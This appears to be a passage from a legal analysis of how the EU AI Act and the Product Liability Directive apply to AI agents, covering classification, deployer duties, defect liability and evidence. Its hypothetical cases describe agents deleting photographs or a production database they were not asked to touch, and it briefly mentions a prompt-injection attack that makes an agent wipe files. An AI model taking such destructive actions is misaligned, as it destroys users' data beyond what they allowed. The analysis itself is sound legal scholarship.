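Whether an agent is classed as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, not on how much access or freedom it has. Making a person approve a hiring agent's choices is not enough alone to take it out of the high-risk class, nor does switching off all of a coding agent's permission prompts put it there.

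Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A tool sold only for programming should not count as high-risk, but an agent sold for any office task might, because it could also sort job applications. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't change the classification, because the Commission would judge them together if they serve one high-risk purpose.

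The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version may differ. Its adoption is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose a company uses its coding agent to rank job applicants by the quality of their sample code. The supplier sold the agent for programming, but recruitment is a listed high-risk use. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It then has to manage risks, write technical documentation and have the system assessed, even though it may only have typed a new prompt.

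A business can make its coding agent much more dangerous through ordinary configuration, such as giving it a production key, connecting it to the customer database and turning off approvals. But as long as the agent's purpose is still coding, the business remains the deployer of a system outside the high-risk class.

The original supplier normally has to help the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But a supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

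Together with the draft guidelines, this gives suppliers a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses. A consistent exclusion keeps the product out of the high-risk class, and a customer who ignores the exclusion takes on all the duties with little information. That is fair to a customer who knowingly breaks the terms, but harsh on a small business that sorts CVs with a general agent and doesn't realise it has taken on those duties.

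### Article 26 and the new dates

The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell their workers before using such a system at work.

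Some of these duties, such as keeping logs, would be useful for coding agents too. But Article 26 doesn't mention narrow credentials or backups, so even a high-risk classification wouldn't have guaranteed the measures that mattered most at PocketOS.

The high-risk duties haven't started. Most were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The legislators delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It would have been hard to demand compliance without them, but the delay leaves job applicants screened by an AI agent without these protections for another 16 months.

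The same regulation weakened one of the few duties that apply to businesses with coding agents. They previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The AI Act therefore doesn't require a business to limit its coding agent's access, approve its deletions or back up the data it can reach. Other EU laws cover some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection against accidental loss. The GDPR would cover a booking database with customers' names but not a database of engine measurements.

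Which authority handles enforcement depends partly on who made the model. The July amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose maker also develops the underlying model, such as Claude Code and Codex. National authorities generally supervise tools built on another company's model, as well as businesses that deploy either kind of tool.

### Liability for a defect, without fault

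The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes software a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. Under the directive, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for its defects.

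A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Whether an agent is defective is likely to be the main point of dispute. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in one of every 100,000 sessions. With 10 million sessions a year, about 100 people lose files. They would argue that nobody expects an assistant to delete files it wasn't asked to touch. The maker would reply that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that a single mistake isn't a defect.

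Several points in the Directive's preamble favour users. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so, as in California, "the agent did it by itself" is not a defence. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. The preamble's example is someone operating machinery, but the same reasoning would also fit a user who has approved dozens of permission prompts and accepts the next one without reading it.

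The maker's argument still has some merit, because the Directive doesn't require compensation for every error. A claimant would have a stronger case by pointing to a missing protection, such as a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for a month. But adding one in a later version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would rarely work for unrequested deletions by agents, because these are well documented.

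### Which products, and in which countries

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It therefore doesn't cover any of the incidents described so far. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

That cut-off is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so an agent that first went on sale in 2025 could come under the new rules later. A bug fix wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but a new default that lets the agent act without approval might, if it creates a hazard that the maker's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

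The Product Liability Directive needs national legislation to take effect, whereas the AI Act, as a regulation, applies directly. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass that legislation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of them had published draft bills. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe, and the firm expects procedural rules to differ between countries.

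In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a company. Judges must still interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the victim may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### Getting the evidence, or doing without it

A person who has lost files usually can't show what went wrong inside the agent. If claimants present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the Directive requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. For an agent, the evidence could include the session log, the permission settings and the maker's own tests for unrequested deletions. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable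 form.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

In complex cases where proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, claimants need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. They can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log of the user's request for the deletion.

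The AI Act's classification also affects liability under the Product Liability Directive, because breaking a safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record what they do. Once that duty applies, a court could presume a defect in a high-risk system that has no logging function. The Act sets no such requirement for an ordinary coding agent, so people harmed by one can't use missing logs to invoke the presumption unless another law requires logs.

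### Several firms, each liable for the whole loss

If the harness and the model inside it are both defective, the victim can claim the whole loss from either maker. Suppose the loss is €4,000 and national law assigns 75% of it to the harness maker. The victim can still collect all €4,000 from the model developer, which then has to recover €3,000 from the harness maker. If the harness maker is bankrupt, the model developer bears that share as well.

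The model developer is liable only if its own component was defective. It can also defend itself by proving that the defect came from the tool maker's design or instructions. If a manufacturer is outside the Union, as Anthropic and OpenAI are, the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the Union can also be liable.

A third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the maker owes. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a defective agent wipe someone's files, the maker can't deduct the attacker's share. The maker may owe less if the victim was careless, for instance by ignoring a security update. Liability caps in suppliers' contracts don't limit these claims.

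The Directive doesn't cover a business that merely uses an agent badly. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it built the agent itself, sells it under its own name, or substantially modifies it and then supplies it or puts it into service. A business that leaves a token with broad permissions in a stray file has done none of these things, so anyone harmed by that mistake needs another legal basis for a claim against it.

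### Two deletions

Suppose a woman asks a personal agent to free up space on her laptop, and it permanently deletes her family photographs. At a software company, another agent deletes the production database. Both agents were defective and came onto the market after the Directive took effect.

| Question | Family photographs | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner claim under the Directive? | Yes, as a private individual | No, because a company can't claim |
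| Does the data count? | Yes, if she never used it professionally | No |
| What can the owner recover? | The cost of restoring the files, and possibly compensation for distress | Nothing under the Directive |
| Does the supplier's liability cap apply? | No | Yes, as far as national law allows |

If a data recovery firm restores the photographs for €1,200, she can claim that sum. The new law sets no minimum claim, even for property damage (Covington, 2025). If she has a free backup, she probably has no financial loss to claim.

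Her position is worst if the photographs are gone for good, because she then has no bill for data recovery to claim, and family photographs have little market value. Most of her loss is emotional, and she can claim for that only if her country's law compensates it. A medically certified psychological illness would count as personal injury.

Her claim also fails if she used the photographs for her work, even if she mostly kept them for herself. The rule for physical property is less strict, since the Directive excludes only things used exclusively for work. She could therefore claim for a laptop she used both privately and for work, but not for files on it that she used in both ways. Legislators made the rule for data stricter to avoid too many lawsuits. It isn't clear whether selling one picture would exclude the whole collection or only that file.

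The software company can't claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive because it isn't a natural person, its data was professional, and the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses such as missed sales. A self-employed programmer is a natural person, but still couldn't claim for the loss of professional data.

The company therefore has to rely on national law and on its contract, which usually contains a liability cap and exclusions. Outside a contract, French law can compensate purely financial loss caused by someone's fault. The main German rule protects listed interests such as health and property, so lost revenue alone usually doesn't qualify. In either country, the company would normally have to prove fault without the evidence rules that help claimants under the Directive.

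There is a reasonable case for treating businesses differently, because they can make backups, buy insurance and negotiate. But a three-person firm has about as much bargaining power as the woman with the photographs.

The Directive could still help other people harmed by the second deletion. In the earlier example, the driver hurt after a note about faulty brakes disappeared is a private individual with a physical injury, so the driver could sue the tool maker, and perhaps the model developer, even though the database belonged to someone else. The rental firm's failure to inspect the brakes wouldn't reduce what the makers owed. The driver would still have to link the crash to the agent's defect, which could be difficult.

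### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people and businesses bring claims under national fault law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

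The proposal would have done little for the software company. A coding agent isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The court could have presumed the causal link only if it found that link excessively difficult to prove, and the company would still have had to prove the supplier's fault. The proposal also didn't cover claims under the contract.

The main argument for a replacement is that the Product Liability Directive covers makers but not careless deployers. Someone harmed by a deployer's agent must prove what the deployer did wrong, often without access to its logs. The outcome can also depend on which of 27 national laws applies. Businesses that lose data have the same difficulty with their suppliers.

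Opponents can point out that the courts haven't yet applied the new Product Liability Directive, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap is. Another law would add compliance costs, especially for small firms that deploy agents. The GDPR already gives individuals some protection against deployers by letting them claim compensation when a breach of its rules, such as poor security, harms them. National judges can also adapt fault law to agents case by case.

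Those are good reasons not to revive the old proposal, whose disclosure rule depended on a classification that leaves out most coding agents. They are weaker reasons to oppose a short law requiring any business that runs an agent with power over other people's data to keep its logs and disclose them in court. Such a law would leave each country's rules on fault and compensation unchanged. Deployers would need some storage and staff time to comply, but many should be keeping these logs for their own protection anyway.
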